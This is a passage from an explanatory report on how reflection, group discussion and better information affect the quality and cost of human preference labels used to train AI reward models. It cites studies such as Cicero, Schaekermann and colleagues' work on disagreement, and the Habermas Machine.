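In annotation, the harm is therefore most likely when a response's value lies in how it reads, as with a joke, a poem or a message of condolence. A rater who has to explain her choice may favour features that are easy to name, such as the number of points covered, and so prefer the checklist B to a reply she would have found more helpful. The harm is much less likely when she is looking for a mistake in the takings, since writing out her reason may make her do the sum. A developer who wants reasons for a matter of taste can ask for them after the rater has made her final choice, although the rater may already be preparing them if she knows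 she will be asked.

### Raters who discuss a disagreement

Discussion has a better record than private reflection, at least on questions with a right answer. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers who disagreed on an answer and let them argue in a chat window. One task was to decide whether a sentence implies that a person lived in a certain place. The rules for this aren't obvious. For example, a national official counts as living in her country, but a city official doesn't count as living in her city.

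The workers' average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points after discussion. Workers in a comparison group only read a counterargument that someone else had written earlier and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 6.8 points. In a second task, a word puzzle with up to ten possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, though only 12 people took part.

Chen and colleagues also read the conversations to find out why workers changed their answers. They attributed most changes to persuasion by an argument (79% in the task about places and 55% in the word puzzle). They attributed the rest to learning the rules (18% and 17%) or agreeing on what something in the question meant (3% and 28%). The benefit of discussion did not clearly carry over to new questions about places. Workers who had discussed earlier questions scored 73.9% on the new ones, and those who had not argued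 at all scored 66.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, separated the effect of hearing reasons from that of thinking again. They used the same kind of question about places and a more subjective one about whether a product review is sarcastic. Their 316 main participants first answered alone. The researchers then formed groups of three, each with one dissenter. The groups discussed the case in two rounds an hour apart before each member answered again. Another 24 people reconsidered their answers without any discussion, and 26 more did so after seeing who had disagreed with them.

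On the questions with known answers, only the people who had a discussion improved significantly. Looking again or knowing that others disagreed had no detectable benefit, though there may have been too few people to detect a small one.

#### Disputes that remain

Workers could also answer "irresolvable", and Schaekermann and colleagues counted a dispute as resolved only if everyone in the group settled on the same label. They report that groups split two against one adopted the majority's label about half the time. Their test statistic implies that either 63 or 73 of 136 such groups adopted it, so at most 73 of these disputes (54%) can have remained unresolved.

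Schaekermann and colleagues take this even split as evidence against groupthink, the tendency to go along with the majority. The evidence is weak because they combine groups that reached no agreement with groups that adopted the dissenter's label. If 50% of groups adopted the majority's label, 45% stayed divided and 5% adopted the dissenter's, the test would find no groupthink, even though groups adopted the majority's label ten times as often as the dissenter's.

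Whether a group resolved a dispute depended partly on the reason for it. In the study's statistical model, the odds of resolving a case were about a ninth as high when everyone in the group called it a matter of personal taste as when nobody did. Vague definitions and contradictory evidence also made agreement less likely. A developer may not want agreement in these disputes. If two raters discuss how warm the café reply should be and still disagree, the discussion has produced two better-informed labels.

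Groups can also agree on the wrong label. The more members of a group thought the question needed expertise, the less likely their agreed label was to be correct. For example, two raters who know nothing about cafés could persuade each other to choose the less realistic of two cash-flow forecasts. The bonus may have encouraged wrong agreement, since workers earned it only if the whole group voted for the same answer.

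### When a group starts on one side

Both studies brought together people who disagreed, which protected against group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that French students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and that students critical of Americans became more critical. Members of such groups mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and may also want to show that they share the group's view.

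Putting raters into groups at random would often create these conditions. If 70% of raters prefer the flattering response A to the checklist B, the chance that three random raters all prefer A is 0.7³, or 34%, and the chance that all three prefer B is 3%.

Simple conformity would distort the labels as well, even if nobody's opinion became more extreme. Suppose that every group of three adopts the view of its majority. The share of labels for A then becomes

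$$0.7^3 + 3 \cdot 0.7^2 \cdot 0.3 = 0.784$$

In a Bradley–Terry model, A's lead grows from 0.85 to 1.29 points, although no one has learned anything about either response. The developer also has fewer independent judgements than labels, because each discussion influenced three labels.

A group also cannot discuss an alternative that none of its members has thought of. Raters who have used only flattering assistants may exchange good reasons for preferring a particular kind of praise without anyone mentioning a blunt reply. One member with different experience may not be enough to prevent this. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups tend to dwell on facts everyone already has and neglect those that only one member knows. A developer could reduce both risks by showing response C to the whole group and asking for private labels before and after the discussion.

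### Deliberating about statements and rules

Some projects use deliberation to write a statement or a set of rules instead of labelling responses. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024 and tested on 5,734 British residents. Participants write their opinions on a political question. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a language model then drafts group statements and a reward model predicts how far participants will endorse them. Participants criticise the draft, and the system revises it. More than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

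This kind of endorsement is weaker than a considered preference. The system looks for common ground, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines as what participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, not necessarily what they deeply believe. The system also doesn't inform participants, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, so they have to learn the relevant facts elsewhere. It can help them hear reasons by passing on other people's opinions, but a model that summarises thousands of contributions may leave some out. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which language models' summaries underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions.

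People may not want a machine in this role either. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. However, the participants judged the idea rather than actual statements.

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about how language models should behave. They conclude that discussing actual model outputs helps draw out norms that people hold but have not put into words. The study produced a set of norms but did not test whether participants would label responses more accurately or more stably afterwards.

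Starting from outputs has an advantage over asking people to vote on abstract rules. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) points out that a vote on a rule mixes a person's prediction of what the rule would cause with her preference for that outcome. A café owner might reject the rule "always check the user's figures" because she expects a lecture, then accept it after reading response C.

The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) *Community Models* describes an earlier project in which CIP and Anthropic ran a deliberative process with a representative sample of the American public, then fine-tuned a Claude model on the resulting principles.

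### The cost of a considered label

| Study | Plain judgement | With reflection or discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues, apple study | 16 seconds per label | 16 minutes of dialogue, once per person |
| Chen and colleagues, task about places | $0.05 per answer | $0.60 per answer with a written justification and one discussion |
| Schaekermann and colleagues | $0.10 per answer | At least $0.60 per disputed answer |

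The more a reflective dialogue is used, the less time it takes per judgement, because the resulting model can predict any number of one person's judgements. A discussion has to be useful enough in each case to justify the time it takes. Chen and colleagues found that a discussion took workers almost four minutes on average, while reading a single counterargument took 14 seconds.

For $0.55, a developer could instead buy 11 plain answers to the same question. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority of 11 will be right 75% of the time. But if most raters are misled by the same false figure and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 25% of the time. In that second case, discussion is worth the money if someone who has done the calculation can persuade the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that collecting more noisy labels may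 be better value for ordinary training data, and that developers should save discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions.

A cheaper way to correct a shared mistake is to give each rater better information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a series of open reward models, compared labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses with labels from annotators who had more information. When annotators also received notes on the type of task and the qualities to look for, their labels improved the reward model by 1.1 points on the researchers' tests. When they could also use search engines and advanced language models, the improvement was 3.2 points. The annotators labelled different data in each condition, but this can explain a difference of only about 0.6 points. However, the annotators may have adopted the language models' opinions along with their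 facts, as BIT's participants seem to have done with the magazine.

Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable test for discussion, with one reward model trained on raters' first labels and another on the same raters' labels after they talked. The gains in Cicero and in the study by Schaekermann and colleagues come from questions with known answers, so they don't show whether discussion would improve reward models trained on judgments of flattery or tone.

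None of the trials on annotation or AI advice asked people weeks later whether they stood by their revised answers. Blair and colleagues interviewed participants right after labelling, and BIT, like Chen and colleagues, gave people new questions within the same study. Of the experiments described here, only the poster experiment followed up weeks later, and it found that people who had thought about their reasons were less satisfied than those who had not.
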